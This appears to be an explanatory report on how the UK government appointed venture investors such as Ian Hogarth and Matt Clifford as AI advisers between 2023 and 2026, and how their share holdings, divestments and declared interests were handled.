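# Technology investors as UK government AI advisers: declared interests, share sales and resignations, 2023 to 2026

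## How outside advisers enter UK government and what binds them

Since 2023, UK governments of both main parties have given working venture investors leading roles in artificial intelligence (AI) policy. Venture investors buy stakes in young private companies and make money if a few of them grow large. Ian Hogarth, co-founder of the investment firm Plural, became the first chair of the government's AI taskforce in June 2023. Matt Clifford, co-founder of the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, advised the Prime Minister and wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which set out how Britain should build and use AI. James Wise, a partner at Balderton Capital, chairs the Sovereign AI fund, through which the state backs British AI companies.

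Ministers wanted these advisers for their inside knowledge of the industry. That knowledge came partly from owning stakes in it, so a decision about regulation, computing power or public money could change the value of what they held. Governments usually deal with this problem by asking for disclosure and setting conditions, and seldom turn the person away. How much they ask depends on the kind of office the person takes up.

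### Four routes into government

Most people who work in a department are permanent, salaried civil servants. The department recruits them on merit through competition, overseen by an independent regulator, the Civil Service Commission. A department can skip the competition to fill an urgent or short-term post for up to two years, or to hire somebody with highly specialist skills, according to *How can ministers bring external support into departments?*, an explainer from the Institute for Government think tank. The Commission must approve these exceptions for posts at director level and above.

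*Declaration and management of outside interests*, the UK government's guidance for departments, sets fairly detailed rules for civil servants. Candidates declare relevant shareholdings, directorships, other jobs and close relatives' interests before they receive an offer. The line manager usually decides what to do about each interest, and senior civil servants confirm every year that their declarations are current. The guidance distinguishes three kinds of conflict, which recur in later arguments about advisers, and none of them requires anyone to profit. A conflict is actual if an existing interest could impair the official's judgement, potential if an interest could do so in future, and perceived if a reasonable person could think it does.

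Special advisers are political staff whom a minister picks personally. The Prime Minister approves each appointment in writing, and they become temporary civil servants without the usual duty of impartiality. Under the Cabinet Office's *Code of Conduct for Special Advisers* (2024), the appointing minister handles discipline, but special advisers declare their interests to the permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, who records how the department will manage each one. Special advisers may not authorise public spending. They also fell under the Business Appointment Rules, which govern the jobs that ministers and crown servants take after leaving government. For two years after leaving, those ranking with the senior civil service had to apply to their old department before taking any new post. For other special advisers, the period was one year.

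Ministers also choose the chairs and board members of public bodies, which range from the BBC to small technical committees, according to the Institute for Government's *The public appointments process*. Pay varies by post. Many of these appointments are regulated, which means that the body is on an official list and the Commissioner for Public Appointments checks that the department followed a published governance code. The department normally holds an open competition.

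The most important route for the AI advisers is the direct ministerial appointment, an office, usually short-term and advisory, that a minister fills without the open competition required for regulated posts. The UK government's *Direct appointments* (2022), a one-page policy paper, was for years the main public account of this route. Direct appointees have no employment contract and are not civil servants. Ministers may not delegate executive authority to them, and the Commissioner has no say over their selection.

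Newspapers have long called such outside advisers "tsars". *Who are the Tsars?*, written by King's College London researchers in Prospect after the West Coast rail franchise fiasco of 2012, reported that Whitehall kept no central record of them. The Cabinet Office still had no government-wide figures in December 2025, its minister said in a written answer (Thomas-Symonds, 2025, *Public Appointments*).

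The Institute for Government counts among direct appointees people who lead a policy review, advise a minister or head a whole team inside a department. The word "advisory" can be misleading, because someone who heads a team may, without signing anything, decide which questions officials work on and whom they hire.

### What a direct appointee had to do before October 2025

The working instructions were in an internal Cabinet Office desk note. Its June 2024 version, *Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (UK government, 2024), replaced one from June 2022. The government first published guidance of this kind on 30 October 2025, as the minister confirmed in another written answer, *Ministers* (Thomas-Symonds, 2025).

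Under the 2024 note, a direct appointment was suitable for a job of less than 18 months, which a minister could extend by up to 18 more. Officials first advised the minister on why this route was better than a competition or a contract, and whether the department could manage any conflicts of interest. The minister could then choose from an internal shortlist, use a search firm or invite applications. The Secretary of State and Number 10 had to be told the proposed name before it was announced. The department expected the appointee to work unpaid, although the permanent secretary could agree to reasonable pay.

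Once the minister had a preferred candidate, the department ran due diligence checks and considered possible conflicts of interest. After the minister confirmed the choice, the appointee made a formal declaration of interests, telling the department in confidence about money, jobs and family ties that could conflict with the role. An official who found a serious problem at that stage had to undo a decision the minister had already made.

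A senior civil servant acting as the appointee's sponsor then assessed the interests, or the permanent secretary did so in high-profile cases. The official had to be satisfied that no actual conflict remained and that the department had dealt appropriately with any conflict an outsider might reasonably perceive. Otherwise, the appointment was not to go ahead. The test was strict as written, but the note did not list remedies for particular holdings, set a value below which a holding ceased to matter or give a deadline for a sale, so much depended on one official's judgement of what was appropriate.

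Officials use the term "mitigations" for the conditions usually set to reduce a conflict of interest. Divestment means selling or giving up a holding so that its owner no longer gains from it. Recusal means staying out of a discussion or decision in which one has an interest. An appointee may also promise to make no new investments in a given field. Under the desk note, the department included information about managing conflicts in the appointment letter, with a reminder to declare any new interests. It also asked for an updated declaration every year.

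The letter also had to refer to the Cabinet Office's *Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies June 2019*. Under the Code, members must make sure that no conflict arises, "or could reasonably be perceived to arise", between their public duties and private interests. They must stay out of any matter in which they have a financial interest, may not use official information for personal gain, and must tell the department before taking on another job.

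The Code fits a board member much better than a lone adviser. Its minimum standard is a public declaration, usually in the register of the body on whose board the person sits. An adviser to a minister might not sit on a board or belong to a body with a register, and under the 2022 policy paper direct appointees made their declarations in confidence. The UK government desk note acknowledged in a footnote that some parts of the Code might not apply to direct appointees, and asked departments to say which ones in the terms of engagement, which readers outside government could not see.

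### What the public could see, and what happened after a breach

Departments had to announce each direct appointment and publish its terms of reference, a short description of the job. They also had to keep the declaration and the appointment letter on file, but publishing either was optional, something that "may be appropriate" in some cases. Before October 2025, a department could therefore follow the desk note fully without telling the public what its adviser owned.

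Parliament and outside reviewers had pressed for more transparency since the Greensill affair of 2021. The affair concerned Lex Greensill, a financier who had been an adviser in David Cameron's government while running his own finance company. Nigel Boardman, the lawyer who reviewed the affair, recommended a clearer and more transparent process for direct appointments. The Cabinet Secretary, Simon Case, told MPs that a public register of them was "an obvious thing to do". In July 2023 ministers replied in *Strengthening Ethics and Integrity in Central Government*, promising to publish the guidance on these appointments, make departments list their direct appointees annually and put terms of reference online. They rejected MPs' proposal that departments share the letters of engagement with select committees. None of the promises covered declarations of interests. After the 2024 election, the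 Institute for Government found that departments had not published even the lists.

A breach of the Code counted as a breach of the terms of appointment, and every appointment letter had to contain notice and termination provisions, so the minister could end the appointment. Concerns went to the permanent secretary or a senior official, and neither the Code nor the desk note gave an outside body power to investigate. The appointing minister answered to Parliament.

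Misusing official information could also have legal consequences. The Cabinet Office warned board members in a footnote about breach of confidence and insider dealing. The insider dealing offence is less of a threat to venture investors because it concerns securities traded on regulated markets, and most start-ups have no listed shares.

The rules covered even less after an appointment ended. The Business Appointment Rules apply to ministers and crown servants, and the Code leaves a member's next job to any rules the particular body has. The desk note's minimum contents for an appointment letter included confidentiality but not later employment. A department that wanted to restrict where its adviser worked next had to add that term itself.

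### What a venture investor owns

A permanent secretary reviewing a venture investor's declaration has to deal with several kinds of assets, and no single remedy works for all of them. For example, a hypothetical adviser on AI policy might be a partner in a fictional investment firm called Birch.

The adviser directly owns 1% of Alder, a £10 million start-up that sells software for testing AI systems. If a government contract doubles Alder's value, the adviser is £100,000 richer on paper. The link between the government's decision and the adviser's gain is clear. Selling the shares breaks that link, but a private company's shares have no ready market and a sale may need the company's consent.

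The adviser also owns a quarter of Birch itself. Venture firms commonly charge investors such as pension funds about 2% a year for managing their money. If a state investment body commits £50 million to Birch's next fund, the firm earns an extra £1 million a year, and a quarter of that belongs to the adviser before costs, whether or not any start-up succeeds. The adviser therefore has a conflict of interest over public money for investment funds and, more loosely, over anything that makes Birch attractive to investors, including the prestige of having a partner in Downing Street.

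An adviser may also be entitled to carried interest, the share of a fund's profits that goes to the people who run it. It is commonly 20%, payable once the outside investors have their money back. Suppose a Birch fund has already repaid its investors and owns a tenth of Cedar, a data centre builder, and new planning rules lift Cedar's value from £40 million to £200 million. The fund's holding gains £16 million. If the fund sells, £3.2 million of that gain is carried interest, and an adviser entitled to a tenth of it receives £320,000, possibly years after leaving government. A partner can rarely sell carried interest as they would shares. Recusal is not much easier, since a fund may hold dozens of technology companies and a national AI plan will affect most of them.

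The adviser's remaining asset is a £100,000 stake (0.2%) in a £50 million fund that other people manage. If the fund makes £5 million on one company, the adviser's share is about £8,000 after the managers take theirs. The adviser did not pick the company and may not learn its name until the next report to investors. This makes deliberate favouritism unlikely, but it also means the adviser cannot declare the interest, or step aside because of it, until they know the company's name.

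A register entry of "partner, Birch" would disclose the job but not the ownership stake, the carried interest or the companies Birch has invested in. Even the UK government guidance for civil servants, which lists eleven categories of interest, has headings for shareholdings and business interests but not for carried interest, which would have to go under financial interests in general.

### The American comparison

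The United States has a legal category for temporary experts, the special government employee. Section 202 of Title 18 of the US Code defines this as an officer or employee who performs temporary duties, paid or unpaid, for no more than 130 days in any 365. Congress created the category in 1962 because it concluded that the government could not get the expertise it needed if experts had to abandon their private careers for a temporary post, according to *Special Government Employees*, an archived page of the US Office of Government Ethics. British ministers make much the same case for direct appointments.

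In the US, Section 208 of Title 18 makes it a crime for federal staff, including special government employees, to take part in a matter that affects their financial interests. According to the US Department of Justice's *Summary of Government Ethics Rules for Special Government Employees* (2006), the interests that count include those of a spouse, a general partner and any organisation in which the person is a partner or director. Birch's interests would therefore count as the adviser's own. Section 216 sets the penalty at up to one year in prison, or five for a wilful breach. Some small holdings are exempt, such as securities worth up to $15,000 in a matter involving specific parties. Above that level, the adviser must stand aside or get a waiver from a designated official. For members of federal advisory committees, the official can grant a waiver by certifying in writing that the need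 for their services outweighs the potential conflict.

American advisers do not necessarily have to give up more than British ones. The US Department of Justice tells its own staff that it would "only rarely" require them to sell assets, and special government employees on lower rates of pay file their financial reports confidentially. Federal ethics regulations also exclude broad policy choices that affect a large and diverse group from section 208, so an adviser writing a national AI strategy might fall outside it for much of the work. But where section 208 applies, it is a fixed rule that a named official can waive and prosecutors can enforce. A British direct appointee was bound instead by a letter, whose terms could be stricter than American law and could require a sale. Its force depended on what the department had asked for and on a minister's willingness to dismiss the adviser. General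 offences such as bribery and misconduct in public office also applied in Britain, but they cover corruption and serious abuse, not an undeclared or badly managed conflict of interest as such.

### The Vaccine Taskforce precedent

Ministers had put a venture investor in charge of a government team before they turned to AI. In May 2020 they asked Kate Bingham, a managing partner at the biotechnology investor SV Health Investors, to chair the Vaccine Taskforce, a group of officials and industry specialists set up to find and buy Covid-19 vaccines. According to the *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham* (Bingham, 2025) to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the Health Secretary contacted her on 5 May, she accepted the next day, and the Cabinet Secretary's letter of appointment reached her on 15 May. Bingham, whose husband was then a Treasury minister, was appointed without a formal open selection.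 The post was unpaid and due to last six months.

The checks on Bingham's interests were nonetheless substantial. A health department official examined her activities in companies and SV's funds, and the Cabinet Office signed off the result. She filled in a detailed declaration for the business department, which housed the Taskforce, and updated it while in post. She left the board of Alchemab, a biotechnology company, and an Oxford University committee on spin-out companies. No SV fund was to invest in Covid-19 vaccine companies during her term. SV also managed a listed investment trust, for which it paused all buying and selling of vaccine stocks in 2020 and for twelve months after she left. Bingham said this stopped the trust from keeping its holdings in line with the market when vaccine shares made up a material part of the index, so the trust's shareholders bore some of the cost of her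 public service.

She thought the vetting was "thorough and impressive". She could not recall anyone telling her about a code of conduct beyond the conflict rules, and her letter did not mention one. The 2022 policy paper and the later desk notes at least corrected that omission.

Unusually, the Taskforce's chair reported directly to the Prime Minister and was not accountable to the business department. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, recorded this in its *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020). She set the overall direction, while a panel of ministers approved the vaccine contracts. By December 2020, 38 people in the Taskforce had registered at least one conflict of interest, and the department's personnel staff and the Taskforce's programme office shared the register weekly.

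In November 2020, the press raised questions about a risk that the vaccine ban did not address. British Patient Capital, a state-owned investor that the business department oversaw, was putting £49 million into a fund run by SV. In a Guardian report that East Devon Watch reposted as *Vaccine taskforce chief may benefit from £49m UK investment* (2020), the department said that Bingham had stepped back from her full-time role at the firm, had declared her interest in the investment and was subject to "appropriate mitigations". It did not specify the mitigations there. Labour politicians wanted to know what stepping away meant in practice, according to Pharmafile's *Head of UK vaccine taskforce grilled over government investment* (2020).

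There was a similar exchange over Alchemab. Goodwin pointed out in the London Economic that the SV fund had invested in the company and that Bingham was still a partner in the firm. The department replied that she no longer had knowledge of Alchemab's operations or influence over them. That may well have been true, but it covered only her control over the company. Leaving a board does not by itself end a partner's share in the profits of a fund that owns the company. These questions concerned how the department had handled her interests, and they are not evidence that any interest influenced a vaccine purchase.

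Three years later, ministers modelled a new AI taskforce on the Taskforce. Tech Monitor reported in June 2023 that the new body, like the earlier one, had delegated authority to move faster than government normally can, and that its chair, Hogarth, had agreed to sell certain AI holdings before he started.

That body, which tests advanced AI systems for the state, began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute in November, and has been the AI Security Institute since February 2025. In February 2023 the government broke up the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, home of the Vaccine Taskforce, and the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) took over science and AI. DSIT also sponsored the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research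 that Clifford had chaired since 2022. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) took over that sponsorship in 2026.

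## 2023: Ian Hogarth's appointment to the AI taskforce and the sale of his AI shares

On 18 June 2023 the government announced that Ian Hogarth would chair its new Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are general-purpose AI systems trained on huge amounts of data, such as those behind ChatGPT. Hogarth had studied machine learning at Cambridge, co-founded the concert discovery company Songkick in 2007 and co-founded Plural, an early-stage venture firm, in 2021. He had invested in more than 150 companies, over 50 of them in AI.

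From 2018, Hogarth and Nathan Benaich published the annual State of AI Report, which covers research, business, safety and politics. In April 2023 he argued in the Financial Times that the race to build "God-like AI" was dangerous and might lead to human extinction. When ministers appointed him, he owned shares in AI developers but had publicly called for them to slow down.

The government's press release *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* cited Hogarth's commercial experience and his connections across the AI sector. UKTN's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI taskforce* reported that people in the industry mostly approved. James Clough, co-founder of the start-up Robin AI, called him a great choice. Ed Stacey of the investment firm IQ Capital was "cautiously supportive", but worried that the taskforce might favour a certification system like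 the one for medicines, which he thought would slow innovation. Investors evidently expected the taskforce's advice to affect the companies they owned.

### Budget and powers

The government had committed an initial £100 million to the taskforce in April. Hogarth reported directly to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and to the Technology Secretary. His team was to research AI safety before an international summit that Britain would host that autumn, and to inform work on shared international standards. It also had the more commercial purpose of building British capabilities in foundation models.

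The government promised the chair and the taskforce "delegated authority", which is hard to reconcile with its 2022 policy paper ruling out executive authority for direct appointees. Civil servants probably held the formal power to spend. In September 2023 Ollie Ilott, who had led the Prime Minister's domestic private office, joined as the taskforce's director, according to *Frontier AI Taskforce*, a summary by the technology trade body techUK. A chair with direct access to the Prime Minister could still strongly influence what the director's staff worked on.

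The taskforce also expected to see confidential technology. UKTN reported that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give it early or priority access to their models for safety research. Hogarth owned shares in Anthropic, so without a sale he would have led the government's examination of three competing companies while holding a stake in one of them.

On 7 September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. In a statement to Parliament twelve days later, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023), ministers said the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risks to public safety and global security. The original funding announcement had put more weight on helping Britain adopt safe AI. Such a change can create conflicts between a chair's duties and interests in additional companies, and the government had promised regular checks as the work developed.

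### The holdings he agreed to give up

According to the June press release, Hogarth had agreed to measures to mitigate conflicts of interest, including the sale of personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. The government did not name the companies until much later, in DSIT's published register, *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. DSIT found that four of his investments fell directly within the taskforce's scope, and he also sold a fifth.

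| Company | Business | In scope? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Develops the Claude AI models | Yes | Sold |
| Conjecture | Researches AI safety | Yes | Sold |
| Lakera | Sells security software for AI applications | Yes | Sold |
| Stability AI | Develops image-generating models | Yes | Kept, but he can receive no personal gain |
| Faculty | Sells AI services, including to government | No | Sold |

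The four in-scope companies could gain or lose from the taskforce's work in different ways. Anthropic and Stability AI built the kind of models it might test, and a damaging result or a strict new rule could reduce the companies' value. Conjecture and Lakera worked on making AI safer, and might find new customers if the government funded more safety research or pressed companies to buy protective software.

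DSIT does not explain why Hogarth kept his Stability AI shares or how the arrangement works. He might, for instance, have promised any proceeds to charity or transferred the right to them to someone else. Either would remove his financial motive to favour the company, but not necessarily his shareholder votes or access to company information, which DSIT does not mention.

Faculty is a London AI company with substantial government contracts. The department did not think Faculty fell within the taskforce's scope, and Hogarth's sale of his shares went further than the agreement required. The sale was a sensible precaution against a perceived conflict, since an outsider could reasonably have doubts about an AI adviser who held shares in one of the government's AI suppliers.

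Hogarth declared other financial interests to the permanent secretary. DSIT judged them unrelated to the taskforce's work, so it imposed no mitigations and did not name them. It treated his wife's investments the same way, but recorded that she runs Supercritical, a carbon removal start-up. Some of the 50 or more AI companies he had backed may have failed or been sold by 2023, and he may have held stakes in others through Plural. But the public cannot tell how many he still had stakes in, or check whether DSIT was right to judge the unnamed interests unrelated.

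That line mattered because DSIT asked whether a company related *directly* to the taskforce's work. If the taskforce had recommended the kind of certification system Stacey feared, costs would have risen for many companies that merely build products on top of foundation models, but this test would not necessarily have covered them. A much wider test would have been difficult to apply to someone with so many investments, and might have ruled out nearly every experienced AI investor.

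Hogarth also agreed to recuse himself from procurement decisions involving any company in which he had a financial interest. In its summary, DSIT does not mention recusal from other decisions that could affect a company, such as which models to test first or which risks to publicise. For those decisions, the agreement relied on his having given up the relevant shares.

Finally, he promised not to share non-public information from the role with his outside interests. Someone who knows what a laboratory's next model can do may have a good idea of which start-ups it will put out of business. Hogarth could keep that knowledge from his partners at Plural, but he could hardly forget it when considering new investments himself. The Code of Conduct separately barred him from using official information for private gain, although such a breach would be very hard to detect.

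### The rule on the sale price

Selling shares in a private company can take months, during which the seller's decisions in public office might raise the shares' value. DSIT therefore calculated the price as at June 2023, when Hogarth became chair, regardless of what the shares were worth on the day of sale.

Suppose an adviser's shares are worth £100,000 at appointment and £300,000 a year later, when the sale goes through. The adviser receives £100,000 and the buyer keeps the £200,000 rise. The adviser gets none of the rise, whether it came from a government decision, a technical advance or a general boom in AI. Officials therefore do not have to work out how much of it the adviser caused, which would be almost impossible. Hogarth's terms were stricter on this point than those for American officials, who normally receive the market price when they have to sell shares.

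The rule works best if the adviser knows about it from the first day. An adviser who expects to receive £300,000 has a reason to help the company until the sale, even if an official later cuts the price to £100,000. DSIT describes the pricing as part of an agreement that took effect on Hogarth's appointment, which suggests he knew about it from the start. The June press release mentioned sales but not the pricing.

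Private shares can also be hard to price because they have no daily market price. Officials may have to rely on the price from the company's last funding round, which could be many months old. Investors in those rounds also often receive better rights than earlier shareholders, which makes their shares worth more.

The buyer's identity also matters, because under the rule the buyer gains whatever the adviser loses. In the example, a sale to a relative or business partner would leave the £200,000 with someone close to the adviser. DSIT did not publish the names of Hogarth's buyers. Nothing in the public record suggests that he sold to anyone connected with him, but a short statement that the buyers were independent would have settled the question.

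A further difficulty arises if the price falls. If the adviser's shares are worth only £40,000 by the time of the sale, no ordinary buyer will pay £100,000 for them. The department then has to accept a sale at the lower price or find another way to remove the interest, such as an arrangement like the one for Stability AI. DSIT has not said that a falling price was the reason for that arrangement.

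The rule may have cost Hogarth a lot of money on his Anthropic shares. The company was valued at a little over $4 billion in its May 2023 funding round, according to press reports. Anthropic announced funding at a valuation of $183 billion in September 2025, while Hogarth was still chair, and at $380 billion in February 2026. The price of each share rose by less than those figures imply because the company issued new shares. DSIT never published the size of his stake, the date of the sale or the proceeds, so outsiders can't calculate how much he gave up.

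### His continuing work at Plural

Hogarth stayed at Plural, where he is a general partner. DSIT recorded that he would continue his normal business activities while he was chair, including his duties to the firm. He agreed to stay out of Plural's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope, and to step back from any direct economic interest in those companies, except where he was only a minority passive investor in a collective fund.

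Hogarth's recusal applied only to him. His partners could still invest Plural's money in an AI laboratory or a maker of AI safety tools, provided he took no part in the decision. Kate Bingham's ban on vaccine investments in 2020 was broader, because it covered all her firm's funds.

A partner who stays out of a decision can still profit from it. The partner at the fictional firm Birch would receive the same £320,000 of carried interest from Cedar, the data centre builder, even if they took no part in any meeting about the company. Only giving up the economic interest removes the gain, which is why that part of Hogarth's agreement was so important.

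Its wording leaves some doubt about how much he gave up. A general partner helps run a fund, so he would not normally count as a passive investor in it, and the exception should not apply to him there. But a lawyer might describe carried interest as an *indirect* interest in the companies the fund owns, because it reaches the partner through the fund. DSIT does not mention carried interest in the register, though officials may well have dealt with it in the full, unpublished agreement.

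In 2024 Plural continued to back AI companies, investing in Robin AI, whose co-founder had welcomed Hogarth's appointment, and Helsing, a German defence AI company. It also led a funding round for Oriole Networks, which is developing optical networks for AI data centres. DSIT's register lists Plural but not the companies in its funds, so readers have to find these investments themselves and cannot tell whether officials considered each one.

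The register does list Hogarth's own directorships. By February 2025 he sat on the boards of Oriole, the fusion energy company Proxima Fusion and the content moderation start-up Unitary, which Plural had backed before he became chair. He also chaired Phasecraft, which develops software for quantum computers. DSIT attached no specific mitigation to any of them. That is defensible on a narrow reading of the institute's work, since testing advanced AI models has little to do with fusion reactors. The case is weaker for Unitary, which uses AI to screen online content, and for Oriole, because demand for its product depends on how much computing power AI developers buy.

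### Questions from the House of Lords

On 12 September 2023 Hogarth gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, the type of foundation model that produces text. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) also lists Ben Brooks, Stability AI's head of public policy, as a witness. The committee chose its own witnesses, and there was nothing improper about the two men appearing together, but the government had not published that Hogarth owned shares in Stability AI.

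Ten days later the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, wrote to DSIT to ask what it had done about Hogarth's potential conflicts. Sarah Munby, the department's permanent secretary, replied on 19 October that she had reviewed his direct and indirect holdings in detail, and that she and Hogarth had signed a statement of the measures they had agreed (Munby, 2023). She declined to publish the statement because it was "commercially sensitive", but offered to meet Stowell to discuss the matter.

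There can be good reasons for such secrecy. A buyer who knows that someone has to sell can hold out for a lower price, and a start-up may not want the public to know who its shareholders are. The first reason was weaker in Hogarth's case, because the agreement fixed the price by reference to June 2023, and it would no longer apply once a sale was complete. Neither reason seems to require withholding the general terms, which DSIT published a year later.

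In June the government had said that it was putting mitigations in place "with effect from the start of his role", but the letter showed that four months later Munby was still putting them in place for each holding. Both statements could be true if the agreement bound Hogarth from the start and the sales took longer. In that case he may still have owned some in-scope shares during the taskforce's first months, with only the pricing rule to stop him profiting from them. DSIT has not published the dates that would settle this.

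Munby added that the standard Business Appointment Rules would apply to taskforce appointees when their terms ended. This went beyond the Cabinet Office's minimum terms for direct appointees, which did not cover later jobs. The principal requirements in Hogarth's published register do not include this condition, so it is unclear how the department meant to apply the rules to a chair who had kept working for his firm throughout.

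### Criticism of the taskforce's other advisers

In October 2023 The Citizens, a non-profit that investigates data and democracy, published a report on the members of Hogarth's taskforce. Byline Times also published the findings, as *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. The Citizens alleged that the group was "riddled with conflicts of interest" and too close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors fund much research on AI risk. It argued that these ties explained why the government focused on possible future catastrophes and neglected harm that AI was already causing.

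Byline Times asked DSIT whether Paul Christiano, an advisory board member who had run a research team at OpenAI until 2021, still had a financial interest in the company. The department did not answer. A stake in OpenAI would have been the same kind of interest that Hogarth had to sell, and the company had promised the taskforce early access to its models. Christiano also led the Alignment Research Centre, one of the taskforce's technical partners, which gave him at least a potential conflict of interest, though recusal can usually manage such conflicts. The Citizens did not establish whether he owned any OpenAI shares or whether the taskforce had paid his centre.

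The case against Matt Clifford, the advisory board's vice-chair, was less direct. He was on sabbatical from Entrepreneur First, which had raised £130 million the year before from investors including Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of the founders of DeepMind. Their investment did not give Clifford a stake in DeepMind, which belonged to Google, but a reasonable observer might have thought he would be reluctant to upset his company's backers, so a perceived conflict was arguable. The Citizens paid little attention to the start-ups that Entrepreneur First owned.

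Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, runs the Mila institute in Montreal. Google had given Mila about $10 million in stages since 2016. He had also co-founded Element AI, which the software company ServiceNow bought in 2020 for $230 million, with $10 million of payments to key employees, including him. He still advised ServiceNow, and The Citizens pointed out that the company did business with the NHS and several government departments. The report did not connect any of those contracts to a decision by the taskforce.

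The complaint about David Krueger, one of the taskforce's researchers, concerned his funding. Byline Times wrote that he had personally received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies. The Citizens' own list shows five awards from grant-makers, the largest being $1 million from Open Philanthropy. Such awards usually pay for research, and neither Byline Times nor The Citizens says how much of the money, if any, was personal income. A researcher's funders may influence which problems he thinks are important. Selling shares or withdrawing from discussions would not remove that influence, but it is a fair argument for recruiting people with a wider range of views.

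The sample was also selective, and four people with ties of varying strength are not a sound basis for judging the whole group. DSIT's first progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), described an advisory board drawn from AI research and national security. techUK's summary also lists Dame Helen Stokes-Lampard, a former chair of the Royal College of General Practitioners, whom the critics did not discuss.

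The Citizens also asked why public money was being "funnelled into private enterprise", but neither publication identified a payment by the taskforce to a company in which one of its advisers had a stake, or reported what Hogarth owned. Byline Times quoted the government's promise to manage his conflicts and asked whether the promise covered everyone else.

The government's published answer was a single sentence in the progress report, which said that all appointments would comply with DSIT's normal conflicts policy. The department did not respond when Byline Times asked what that meant in practice. The investigation made a much stronger case about this lack of transparency than about the conflicts themselves. Nobody outside the department could tell whether officials had examined every adviser as carefully as Munby examined Hogarth.

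### The register and the end of his term

DSIT first published *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024) on 18 October 2024, sixteen months after he started and nearly a year after Munby's letter. A new government had taken office by then. Publication was still optional. But throughout the taskforce's early work, including the November 2023 summit, the public had no official list of the companies whose shares its chair had to sell.

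Hogarth's first term ran from 12 June 2023 to 11 December 2024, the full eighteen months that officials then allowed for a direct appointment. DSIT extended it to 9 February 2025 and then reappointed him until 9 December 2025, by which time the body had become the AI Security Institute. DSIT updated the register in February 2025 to include the new term.

The AI Security Institute's website has given the impression that Hogarth stayed on as chair. Its page about the organisation described him as "Our Chair" alongside an interim director, Adam Beaumont, who held that post from autumn 2025 until August 2026, but the text may date from before Hogarth's term ended. In *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, a written answer to Parliament on 18 December 2025, Murray (2025) listed the chairmanship, a commitment of ten days a year, among appointments that "have now ended", and gave 9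 December as its last day. A minister's answer given after that date is better evidence than an undated web page, so Hogarth most probably left as scheduled.

It is less clear who replaced him. Henry de Zoete, who had helped to set up the institute, took over as its director in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). The next month the government made Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, its vice-chair, but the announcement, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), did not name a chair. At the end of November the institute published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, from its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). No new chair appears to have been publicly announced by early December 2026, a year after Hogarth's last listed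 day.

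## 2024 to early 2025: What Matt Clifford declared and the conditions he accepted

Matt Clifford advised the government on AI under two prime ministers, Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer, while leading the investment firm Entrepreneur First. The firm recruits people who want to start a technology company, introduces them to possible co-founders and invests in their companies. Clifford studied at Cambridge and MIT, worked for the consultancy McKinsey and co-founded Entrepreneur First at 25, according to ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?*. He had also chaired ARIA for two years by the time Labour took office in July 2024.

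DSIT's register, *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, lists four further posts. He was the Prime Minister's representative to the AI Safety Summit from 1 August to 2 November 2023, and joined the advisory board of the AI Safety Institute the next day. He was lead reviewer of the AI Opportunities Action Plan from 22 July to 3 September 2024. On 13 January 2025, the day the government published the plan, he became the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser for a year. The adviser's post was an unpaid direct appointment, and he reported to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, as the minister Feryal Clark told MPs in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford* (2025).

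Some of the register's dates differ slightly from other records. ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2023) already named him as vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board by 8 September 2023. On 8 November he told MPs that his last day as summit representative would be that Friday, and that he would then go "back to private sector life" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023)). According to DSIT's dates, the summit job had already ended and he had been on the institute's board for five days. The differences are small, and a part-time advisory seat is compatible with private sector life. But the conditions on his role as adviser, for example, mostly applied only during the appointment, so the dates affect what he was free to do with his investments.

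The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), the terms of reference for the summer 2024 review, asked Clifford to recommend how Britain could build a globally competitive AI sector and spread AI through the economy and public services. He was also to consider data, infrastructure, regulation and government procurement. A single sentence covered his own interests, saying that officials would work with him to identify and address any potential conflicts.

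### The freedom of information request

On 12 September 2024, nine days after Clifford's review post ended, DSIT received a Freedom of Information request for his declarations and those of Saul Klein, a venture investor on its departmental board. Both held shares in Faculty, a London AI company in which Hogarth had also invested. The requester also wanted some of Clifford and Klein's correspondence with the permanent secretary, and asked how many potential conflicts officials had found during Clifford's review and what they had done about them.

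Public bodies normally have 20 working days to answer such requests. DSIT's *Response* (2024) is dated 10 October, the twentieth working day. That day the department put Clifford's register on GOV.UK, "recognising the wider public interest" in it, and then withheld his declaration from the requester because it could now be read there. This follows the wording of the Act. On 14 October DSIT (2024) opened a page collecting its registers of interests, and on 18 October it added Hogarth's. DSIT has not said that the request prompted it to publish the registers, although the timing makes this likely.

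DSIT still withheld the value of Clifford's shareholdings and some sensitive personal information from his declaration. It also said that it did not hold "a calculated total" of the conflicts it had identified for the review. The lack of a total is not very worrying in itself, because officials could count an investor's dozens of technology holdings as one large conflict with AI policy or as dozens of small ones. But the department could have said which holdings it thought were a problem. Instead, it said only that the permanent secretary had agreed "comprehensive and robust mitigations" covering any conflict that might have arisen.

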